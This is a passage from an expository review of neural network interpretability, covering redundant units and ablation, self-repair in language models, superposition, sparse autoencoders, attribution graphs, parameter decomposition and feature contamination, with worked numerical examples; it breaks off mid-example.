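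Casper and colleagues show with a simple construction that a redundant unit is not always prunable. A unit with activity u and outgoing weight θ contributes θu to the output. Two copies of that unit, with outgoing weights ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), together contribute the same amount. If u and θ are 1 and b is 10, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5. Removing the first copy then changes the output from 1 to −4.5, and removing the second changes it to 5.5. A large ablation effect therefore does not prove that a unit carries anything unique, just as the zero effect in the relay example does not prove that a unit is idle.

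Casper and colleagues argue that a thinner network could give nearly the same answers as the wide one on data like the test set. But implementation invariance applies only to networks whose outputs are equal on every possible input, including the baseline, such as a black image. Removing the surplus units might therefore change the attributions even if the test answers stay the same.

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found that neurons in the last hidden layer of several wide image networks tended to split into groups that were nearly copies of one another. The groups carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. Above a critical width, the number of groups grew in proportion to the layer's width. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025),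 which presents the finding for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a wide network's accuracy keeps improving with width because the network implicitly averages over these near-copies.

The copies are useful because averaging them reduces noise. If each of n groups carries a signal plus independent noise of variance σ², their average carries the same signal with noise of variance σ²/n. Silencing one group out of ten removes a tenth of the signal and usually doesn't change the answer, but a network with ten groups is still more accurate than a network with one. The two networks compute slightly different functions, so their attributions may differ.

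The two studies differ on when duplication occurs. Doimo and colleagues saw redundant neurons only when the network made no errors on its training data and was trained with regularisation, which is any measure against overfitting. Casper and colleagues saw redundancy grow without regularisation, and adding it made only a modest difference. Their looser definition, which counts a weighted sum of many dissimilar neurons as a duplicate, may explain the disagreement.

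### Measuring duplication by information

Partial information decomposition would be a natural way to describe what the units share, but with more than a few units it has far too many terms, and the result depends on a disputed definition of redundant information. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid both problems by computing two averages instead. For units X₁, …, Xₙ and an answer Y, these are

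r̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y)

v̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other units) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y)

The degree of redundancy, r̄, is the average number of units that can each supply a piece of information about the answer on their own. The degree of vulnerability, v̄, is the average number of units that are each needed to obtain a piece of that information. The extreme cases for three binary units are as follows.

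| Three units | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| all three are copies of the answer | 3 | 0 |
| the answer is the exclusive-or of all three | 0 | 3 |
| one is a copy of the answer, and the others are unrelated to it | 1 | 1 |

Both measures are 0 if any two of the three units supply the information together but no single unit does, so the measures are not simply opposites.

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten small networks, each with three hidden layers of five neurons, to classify handwritten digits. Redundancy about the digit rose sharply in all three layers during the first pass through the training data. In the second and third layers it then dipped and rose again, and it always ended higher than in the first. Vulnerability fell over training in every layer of every network.

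They then set single neurons to zero, which reduced accuracy by between 2.8% and 16.9% on average. A neuron's contribution to v̄ predicted the damage fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, while weight sizes, activity statistics and a gradient-based score mostly did not. When the researchers trained networks with dropout, silencing one random neuron of a layer at every step, that layer's vulnerability fell about a hundredfold, and removing a neuron reduced accuracy by less than 0.3%. Redundancy rose only moderately, and in just one of the layers. A network can thus learn to tolerate ablation without storing many more copies of the answer in single neurons.

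Vulnerability was also close to zero in every layer of a larger network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces. Ablation can still damage the output when vulnerability is low. Low vulnerability means that the information survives somewhere in the layer, but, as Gutknecht and colleagues point out, the later layers have fixed weights and may be unable to use it. In the extreme case of the two copies with weights 5.5 and −4.5, vulnerability is zero, yet removing either copy ruins the output.

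Measures of redundancy that ignore the network's output are less useful here. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, define redundancy as how far the units' joint behaviour is from statistical independence. By this definition, two units that copy the same irrelevant coin toss are highly redundant, even though the output doesn't depend on either of them.

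### Compensation after ablation

In the relay example, the surviving unit does exactly what it did before, but parts of a language model can change their activity after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported an early case in a study of how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that whole attention layers can also compensate for one another. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so a network can develop self-repair without having units removed during training.

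Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text instead of a single task. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to the score of the correct next word without passing through later components. Self-repair is then

self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the direct effect)

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was usually incomplete, but it varied so much from word to word that ablating a head sometimes raised the score.

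Part of this repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the scores, these models divide the final representation by a factor S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the representation, so the divisor falls to some smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the score is 10, the direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% rescaling makes up for 0.19 of the missing 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may explain 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, and erase less when there is less to erase. They doubt that any single mechanism explains all of self-repair.

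### Standby units or counterweights

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the question more precise, without settling it, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They returned to GPT-2 small and measured the gap between the scores of the correct name and the competing one. Removing the three main name-mover heads lowered the gap only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

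Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on an intact network may not distinguish a backup unit from a useless one. The relay example shows this if it includes a third unit, h₃ = x, with an outgoing weight of zero. At x = 1, h₂ and h₃ have the same activity, and both have a gradient of 0 and an ablation effect of 0. After h₁ is removed, however, ablating h₂ has an effect of 1, while ablating h₃ still has none. Their method therefore ranks units by how much each one's ablation effect grows after the main units are removed.

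On the name task, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The comparison favours their method somewhat, since the original study also identified the backups by what happened after a knockout. In a stronger test that did not rely on those labels, the researchers removed the main heads and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs so that they could not respond. The gap shrank by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, so these heads do much of the repair. The evidence from other tasks is weaker, since the score agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

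Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, deny that anything switches on. They studied how four language models judge statements to be true or false, a task on which one or two neurons in each model account for slightly more than half of the total effect. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they moved their activity in steps from its normal value towards its value for the opposite statement. The dose λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. They found that the contribution of a later unit r is close to a straight line:

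E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A standby unit's line would stay flat until the core signal had nearly gone, and then rise. A straight line with a negative slope means the unit opposes the core at all times, in proportion to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between.

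A counterweight can look like a backup. Suppose the core contributes 3λ to the output and the counterweight contributes −λ, with λ normally equal to 1, so that the normal output is 2. Setting λ to 0 brings the output to 0, a loss of 2. A researcher who knows that the core contributed 3 will expect a loss of 3 and record a repair of 1, although no other unit has taken over the core's work. The loss is smaller because the counterweight stopped subtracting 1 when the core signal ended.

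Ahmad and colleagues extend this interpretation to GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test follow the line, all acting as counterweights. But their main evidence comes from one task, in which they measure the result at a single word, and the line holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

Both processes may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten heads involved in retrieving information from the language model Pythia-410M, one after another. As more were removed, backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that normally suppress copied words weakened until they barely opposed the output. These results fit a combination of increased backup and reduced suppression better than either alone.

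The dispute matters for attribution to components, because "the core's contribution" is 3 if the investigator holds the other units fixed and 2 if the investigator lets them respond. It matters much less for attribution to inputs, because when an investigator removes a word from a sentence, every later unit responds as it normally would to the shortened sentence, and the change in the output includes their responses.

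### Gradients of components that can replace one another

Ablating one component at a time is slow in a large model, so researchers often use gradients to decide which components matter. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tested this shortcut on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each had four layers and 20 components: 16 attention heads and four blocks of ordinary neurons. Some networks learned to reverse sequences of three to seven numbers, and others learned to sort them. Ye then gave them longer sequences, ranked the components by the size of their gradients, and compared that ranking with how much accuracy fell after replacing each component's output with its average.

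For reversal, the rank correlation between components' gradients and their ablation effects averaged 0.72 over nine random starts. For sorting, it averaged 0.27 over ten starts and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero instead of the average gave similar results. On the sorting task, components with large gradients but small ablation effects were concentrated in the second layer, while those with small gradients but large effects were concentrated in the last.

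Ye's explanation is that the components with large gradients are redundant. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one network, single ablations slightly improved accuracy, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, accuracy fell by 9 points with single ablations and 14 with the joint ablation, so the gap between single and joint ablation varies a good deal with the random initialization.

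The 14-fold figure overstates the excess because it divides the joint loss by the average single loss. If the components acted independently, the joint loss would equal the sum of the single losses. Ye does not state how many components he removed together, but he counts an average of 3.5 overrated attention heads per sorting network. If he removed about that many, the single losses would sum to about 11 points, and the joint loss would still be four times that.

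Some of this effect could arise without any duplication. Ye counts an answer as correct only if the entire sequence is right, so several disturbances that are harmless on their own may together produce one wrong number. The poor rankings may also have causes other than redundancy. Gradients in the second layer were on average more than three times as large as in the last, and Ye notes that a component's position affects its gradient regardless of its importance.

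The study is also a single-author preprint about tiny networks on artificial tasks. Its gradients measure how the training error responds to changes in a component's weights, not in the network's input. The results are therefore a reason to be careful about choosing components by gradient size, but they don't show whether heat maps over inputs are reliable.

### Missed causes and hidden detours

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal studies of neural networks assume the philosopher David Lewis's theory, in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. Tests for this dependence miss causes that are each sufficient alone, as single ablations do in the relay example. Lewis knew that causation does not always require such dependence, so he allowed a cause to act through a chain in which each event depends on the one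 before.

Chains of dependence also make attribution difficult, because the last step may not depend on the first. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. A network can have the same structure. Suppose h₁ = x, h₂ = 1 − x, and the output is h₁ + h₂. At x = 1 the output is 1. It depends on h₁, since setting h₁ to 0 while holding h₂ fixed lowers it to 0, and h₁ depends on x. But setting x to 0 leaves the output at 1, because h₂ rises to 1 as h₁ falls to 0.

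This matters because many studies keep only the components whose removal changes the final output. Earlier research had found that a small language model has a feature for continuing numbered lists, but had not explained how the model builds it. Mueller measured effects on that feature's activity instead of on the model's answer. This revealed earlier steps, in which features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. But tracing every local dependence this way would produce an unmanageable number of features, so Mueller recommends including only some of them.

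Buono, Sheikholharam Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, raise a similar worry about occlusion, which is ablation applied to patches of an input image. A network may use a patch but reach the same answer by another route when the patch is covered, so an investigator may wrongly dismiss the patch as irrelevant. Buono and colleagues connect these alternative routes to superposition, in which several features share the same neurons. They propose Relative Attention Shift, a measure of how much a network's internal processing changes while its output stays the same. They also argue that having many such routes makes a network more robust. Their short workshop paper condenses three unfinished projects and leaves out most of the technical detail, so it is better evidence that the problem is possible than that it is common.

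The constant network h₁ + h₂ outputs 1 for every x, so occlusion correctly gives x a score of zero. Implementation invariance requires this score, because a network that ignored x and always returned 1 would have to get the same one. Telling the two networks apart requires examining their internal units. A large internal change when a patch is covered is not enough to show that the network uses the patch, because covering it also alters units whose activity the later layers ignore. A more convincing test is to cover the patch while holding the suspected backup units at the values they had before it was covered, as Gong and colleagues did with heads. With h₂ held at 0, setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, which confirms that h₂ had been making up for the loss of h₁.

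## Features spread across many neurons

Holding a suspected backup unit fixed works only if the investigator can find a unit that has a single function. Often no such unit exists because the network uses a distributed representation, in which many neurons together represent one feature and each neuron helps represent many features. Unlike an input feature, a feature in this sense is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or a plural noun in a sentence.

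A code can be distributed without being redundant. Suppose that a and b are independent features, each equal to 1 or −1, and that two neurons represent them as

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a − b

Both neurons carry information about both features, but neither duplicates the other. When a and b are equal, h₂ is 0, so whether a is 1 or −1 can be determined only from h₁. When they differ, h₁ is 0, so it can be determined only from h₂. By contrast, the relays h₁ = x and h₂ = x duplicate each other, and each carries only one feature.

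Let the output be ½(h₁ + h₂), which equals a. If a and b are both 1, ablating h₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and ablating h₂ has no effect. If a is 1 and b is −1, the two effects are swapped. Which neuron gets the credit therefore depends on b, even though the output doesn't. If a and b are the network's inputs, attributing the output to them avoids this problem, because all four formulas assign the whole output to a and nothing to b.

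### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets this example's kind of code aside as trivial, because it is only a rotated version of a code with one neuron per feature. He argues that the term "distributed" otherwise covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. To separate them he borrows some coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989 to compare possible codes in the brain. With four colours, four shapes and neurons that are either on or off, three of the codes look like this:

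| Code | Neurons needed | What one neuron represents |
|---|---|---|
| local | 16 | one coloured shape, such as a red circle |
| compositional | 8 | one colour or one shape |
| dense | 4 | nothing by itself, since each coloured shape has its own on-off pattern |

In the compositional code, two neurons together represent the red circle, but each neuron still has a clear meaning, and eight meanings are enough to describe all sixteen objects. The dense code is an extreme case of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. It needs the fewest neurons, but no neuron has a meaning on its own, and a later neuron cannot pick out most colours or shapes with a weighted sum.

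Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same space. Eight on-off neurons have 2⁸ = 256 possible states. If eight features can occur in any combination, they use all 256. If only one thing occurs at a time, each of 256 things can have its own state, but the layer can't represent two of them at once. Real features tend to fall in between. Only a few occur together, which leaves many states unused, and a network can use these to store further features. Thorpe's remaining code mixes the two strategies, representing green with neurons A and B together and a square with D and E together.

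Olah's examples also show a weakness of linear probes, like those Konz and colleagues trained to detect snakes. In the local code, a probe can detect red perfectly by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red shapes. Yet Olah doubts that this network has a "red" feature, because its neurons represent only whole coloured shapes. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the layer contains information about red, but not that the network uses a feature for red to compute its output.

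### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then tries to recover the original:

y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is an adjustable constant for each feature, called a bias. With three features and two dimensions, the directions can be spaced 120° apart like the blades of a fan. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between any two of them is the cosine of 120°, which is −½. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readouts of the three features are

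x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

x₂ − ½x₁ − ½x₃

x₃ − ½x₁ − ½x₂

When only the first feature is present, with value 1, the second reads −½ instead of 0. This unwanted response is called interference. With a bias of 0, the ReLU acts as a threshold that removes some interference but not all of it:

| Features present at value 1 | Readouts before the ReLU | Readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
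| first and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The threshold gives correct readings when only one feature is present. When two are present, it still removes the false reading of the third, but the readings of the two present features are half the size they should be. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the layer's state is the same as if none were.

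Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If three independent features are each present 5% of the time, then when one is present, the chance that at least one other is present is about 10%. If each is present half the time, that chance is 75%. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions, it kept only the two most important ones if features were common, but represented more of them, in overlapping directions, if features were rare. A network without the ReLU never represented more than two, however rare the features were.

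A threshold at zero also fails when directions overlap positively. Five features spaced evenly in two dimensions are 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 produces a reading of 0.31 in each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes these false readings, but it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69 and erases any feature weaker than 0.31.

Interference can also appear in attributions to the input. Suppose the features x₁, x₂ and x₃ are themselves the inputs, and the output is the second readout without a threshold, x₂ − ½x₁ − ½x₃. At the input (1, 0, 0), with a baseline of zero, ablation, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give x₁ a share of −½. A reader might conclude that the network treats x₁ as evidence against the second feature. With a threshold, the output and x₁'s share are both 0 at this input. But at (1, 1, 0), where the thresholded output is ½, x₁ again gets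 −½ from ablation and integrated gradients, and −¼ from the Shapley value.

These shares describe the function correctly, since raising x₁ lowers the output. But the effect may arise only because the network had too few dimensions to keep the features apart, not because x₁ carries any information about the second feature in the data. It is uncertain how often this happens in large networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over from toy models.

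### The route depends on the directions

Gradients remain exact when features are spread across many neurons, because the chain rule adds up an input's effects through every neuron, however many features each one carries. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a layer without an activation function, such as the one that turns words into lists of numbers, a researcher could multiply the neurons' values by any invertible matrix M and undo the change with M⁻¹ in the following weights. Every neuron would then carry something different, but the model's outputs would stay the same, and so, under implementation invariance, would the attributions to its inputs. Spreading features across neurons makes it hard to identify the route that an input's effect takes through the network.

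To name the route, a researcher has to describe the layer's state as a sum of meaningful directions, and superposition allows more than one such sum. The three directions in the 120° example, d₁, d₂ and d₃, add up to zero. The state d₁ is therefore also 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. If the output is the amount of the state that lies along d₁, the two descriptions divide it as follows:

| Description of the state | Share of d₁ | Share of d₂ | Share of d₃ |
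|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃ | 2 | −½ | −½ |

Both rows sum to 1 and are arithmetically correct. Most people would prefer the first because it uses fewer directions, but the network's function doesn't require a sparse description. Researchers may also choose different directions. One may trace an effect through "red" and "circle", while another traces the same effect through "red circle".

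Attributing a language model's output to a word in its input can be too vague to be useful. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Socrates" in "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal." A large share of the attribution for "Socrates" could reflect the word's spelling, its being a name, its capital letter or its role in the logical argument.

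### Sparse autoencoders and their duplicates

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a set of directions from a layer's activity. Given the layer's state h, it computes an activation for each of many candidate features and then tries to rebuild h from them:

aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (h − c) + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

The encoder weights wᵢ determine when feature i is active, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when active. There are many more candidate features than entries in h. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few active features for each input, and this determines the choice between sums like the two above. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

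Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 sparse autoencoders, which ideally would give each concept exactly one feature, and found that many contain near-duplicates, especially among the most dominant features. They measured dominance as the average fraction of the total activation that a feature supplies, and counted two features as near-duplicates if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature, and the ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the autoencoders. In the standard design, about a quarter of the ten most dominant features had a near-duplicate among the other dominant ones.

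A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so these pairs are far from identical, although Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern with cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.9. The ratio measures where duplicates are concentrated, not how common they are overall. The dominant features were also slightly harder to interpret. Given a written description of a feature, a language model ranked three examples correctly by activation 61.8% of the time for dominant features and 64.1% for the others.

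Near-duplicates matter most for attribution when they divide a concept between contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, an autoencoder may learn separate features for colour in different kinds of sentence. Only one of them is active at a time, so the autoencoder still looks sparse, but the attribution goes to "colour in this context" rather than to colour in general. Over many texts, the total attribution for colour is therefore divided among several features, much as an observational Shapley value is divided among copies of an input.

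In an autoencoder trained on the language model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times in their sample and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. They then added each feature's decoder direction to the model's activity at places where neither feature was active. Both directions raised the score of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their other effects were also very similar. This is good evidence of sharding in this pair, but sharding can explain only a minority of the duplicates, because 21.5% of near-duplicate pairs were active at largely separate places.

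### What attribution graphs leave out

A list of features doesn't show how they influence one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, chart these influences for a single prompt using attribution graphs. They first replace a language model's blocks of ordinary neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its sparse features reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the output of the blocks at that layer and later ones. With their largest transcoder in place, an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had excluded prompts on which the original was very confident.

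For each prompt, they then make two corrections. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each word to each other word, at the values they had in the original model, along with the divisors that rescale its activity. They also add an error term at each block, equal to whatever part of the original output the features failed to reproduce. The influence of a feature s on a later feature t is then

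A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is the total weight of all the direct paths from s to t. Each influence is gradient × input, applied between internal features, and the influences on t add up exactly to its input before its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues hold every nonlinear step between s and t fixed, so t's input is a linear function of the earlier activations, and ablation, integrated gradients and the Shapley value would give the same numbers.

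Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". Their graph shows three main paths to the output, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the first letter of each word. "National" has hardly any influence. They suspect that this word mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. The graph can therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.

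The error terms also leave a gap, because they influence later features but nothing in the graph leads into them. If features supply 7 units of a later feature's input and an error term supplies 3, the graph cannot trace the error term's share back to any word in the prompt. Those 3 units may come from features the transcoder never learned.

With the error terms in place, the corrected model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt. This would be true of any transcoder, however poor, because the error terms supply whatever it misses. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so they changed the activity of features and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects usually matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. They also prune each graph to make it easier to read, which typically removes nine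 tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained, but often leaves hundreds of nodes.

### Decomposing the weights

Another approach is to look for parts in the network's weights instead of its activity. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue using neurons scattered over several layers. A single pattern of weights across the whole network could implement the fact, even though no one neuron or layer holds it. If so, removing that pattern should change the output when the network uses the fact and make no difference otherwise.

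Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each as large as the whole network. Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions:

- together they add up to the original weights
- the few components with the highest attributions for an input can reproduce the output for that input
- each component is as simple as possible, which means spanning few directions and few layers

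They tested this on toy networks whose correct decomposition they knew. In Elhage and colleagues' network, which has five features in two dimensions, the components pointed almost exactly along the five feature directions (average cosine 0.998) but were about 10% too small. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the cosine was 0.996.

A harder test involved features spread across two layers. The network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, half in one layer and half in the next. The method found components that mostly matched single inputs and drew on the appropriate neurons in both layers. The match was less clean than when all 50 neurons were in one layer, since more components handled two inputs.

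The method itself relies on gradient attribution to decide which components matter for an input, and gradients vanish where the output is flat. Braun and colleagues suggest using integrated gradients instead. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged the original method impractical because it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. They replaced it with a method based on random ablations, which also avoided the shrinkage.

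In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents. About 10,000 ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each word or word fragment. Every subcomponent of the weights that control attention spanned more than one attention head. Ablating one head at a time, as in many studies of self-repair, may therefore affect several computations but remove only part of each.

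Bushnaq and colleagues required that the subcomponents rated unimportant for an input could be removed in any combination without harming the output, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Their decomposition only partly meets this standard. When they ran the model with only the subcomponents rated important, its predictions were about as good as the original model's had been after 12% of its training. When they extended the search for a damaging combination from 20 steps to 160, the divergence from the original predictions grew about thirtyfold. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but these results mean that subcomponents rated unimportant for an input can still affect the output.

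### Contributions instead of activity

Sparse autoencoders usually describe which features are active, but an active feature may have no effect on the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how much each hidden channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the top class. They did this for 50,000 ImageNet pictures, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together, which they call modes.

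Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer examined, meaning that fewer channels accounted for most of the total, and they became sparser in later layers. Some of the difference from activations is expected. A contribution is roughly a channel's activity multiplied by a slope, and multiplying a list of numbers by varying slopes usually makes the list more uneven. A picture also contains much that is irrelevant to its top class, and channels that respond to it are active without contributing.

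The results of interventions are therefore more informative. Melander and colleagues found the modes most closely associated with the "black widow" class and removed the channels with the largest weights in those modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activations. The method narrows down which channels matter for a class, but a person still has to interpret the set of channels in each mode.

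They also separated each channel's positive and negative contributions before summing them over the image. In early layers, channels that added a lot to the score in some places tended to subtract a lot in others, so a channel's total can be close to zero even if it has large effects on the score in particular places. In later layers, the positive and negative amounts were much less closely related.

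### Whether networks consist of features

All of these methods look for a list of separate features or mechanisms, and such a list may not exist. There is good evidence that networks represent some properties as directions. For example, Elhage and colleagues cite word representations in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". But this doesn't show that everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions, or that each direction has its own meaning.

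A chess program that never moves a knight illegally may contain a representation of the rule for knights, which it consults before each move. It may instead contain many overlapping procedures that together produce only legal moves, with no part that represents the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this second kind of knowledge tacit. He argued that some knowledge has to be tacit, because if applying a rule always required consulting another rule, the process would never end. Similarly, finding a feature that is active on Arabic text only begins to explain how a network recognises Arabic, because it leaves unexplained how the network computes that feature.

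A network might also use internal quantities that correspond to nothing in its input, such as a count of how many times it has repeated a step. Researchers who label features by looking at the inputs that activate them would probably mislabel these quantities. Braun and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't depend on human labels, in which a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism in the weights. Using this definition requires determining whether the mechanisms are distinct.

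The number of parts that a method finds gives some evidence of whether a network has a definite set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a transcoder could, in the extreme, assign a separate feature to every training example, which would describe the data without revealing how the network works. When they enlarged their transcoders from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number in use grew roughly in proportion. But when they allowed their own method between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. A network with a definite set of parts would be expected to produce a stable count, but the stability could also come from the method's bias toward few and simple parts. Bushnaq and colleagues regard whether networks larger than toy models have true mechanisms at all as a philosophical question.

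## Why networks learn patterns unrelated to the answer

Even if a network consists of separate features, some may contribute nothing to its answer. This can happen in several ways, and researchers often use the same word for all of them.

| Kind of pattern | Does it carry information about the answer? | Does the output depend on it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| informative but unused | yes | no | a copy of an input that the model already reads |
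| present inside the network but ignored by the output | sometimes | no | a unit with an outgoing weight of zero |
| uninformative yet useful | not by itself | yes | a suppressor variable, which cancels noise in another input |
| uninformative and useless, yet learned | no | yes | a border of the same colour around every picture |

The hardest learned patterns to explain are those that neither predict the answer nor cancel noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and learning these patterns does not seem to reduce it. Non-robust features are easier to explain because they predict the answer on ordinary data.

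### How a background feature gets into the weights

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks can learn patterns that have no correlation with the answer. The usual explanation for why networks rely on irrelevant patterns is spurious correlation, which can also occur. For example, if most training pictures of cows contain grass, the network learns to use the grass.

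In their model of the data, the answer y is 1 or −1, each half of the time, and every input is a sum of patterns:

x = Σ y zⱼ mⱼ (over core features) + Σ zⱼ mⱼ (over background features)

The mⱼ are fixed directions at right angles to one another. Each zⱼ is the strength of a pattern, a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the answer and of the other strengths. Core features change sign with the answer, so they are enough to predict it perfectly. Background features do not depend on the answer.

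The network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = Σ aₖ ReLU(wₖ · x)

Each outgoing weight aₖ is fixed at 1/m or −1/m, and training adjusts only the weights wₖ. For an example that the network does not yet classify confidently, a training step changes neuron k's weight on background feature j in proportion to

aₖ × y × zⱼ if the neuron is active, and 0 if it is not

Suppose that aₖ is positive and that the background feature has an average strength of 0.5. A linear unit, which has no ReLU, responds to every example. The half of the examples with y = 1 push its background weight up by ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and the half with y = −1 push it down by 0.25. The two pushes cancel, and the unit learns nothing about the background. A ReLU neuron that is active only when y = 1 receives the push of +0.25 but not the push of −0.25. Its background weight therefore grows, even though the background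 is equally strong in both classes. (These figures leave out the constant factor 1/m.)

Neurons become one-sided because of how they learn the core features. Random initialization makes each neuron respond slightly more to one class. If the neuron's outgoing weight favours that class, training strengthens its response to the core features as they appear in that class. In the other class, the same features have the opposite sign, so they push the neuron's input below zero and the ReLU outputs zero. Neurons that favour y = −1 also gain positive background weight, because aₖ and y are both negative, which makes their product positive.

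The push is proportional to the background's average strength. If a background feature averaged zero, a neuron active for every example of one class and none of the other would get no push on average.

### Harmless in training, harmful later

A network with two neurons is enough to show the effect of this extra weight. Let c be the core feature, equal to 1 or −1 like the answer, and let b be the background, which lies between 0 and 1 in training. One neuron responds to each class, and both have picked up the background:

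f(c, b) = ReLU(c + b) − ReLU(b − c)

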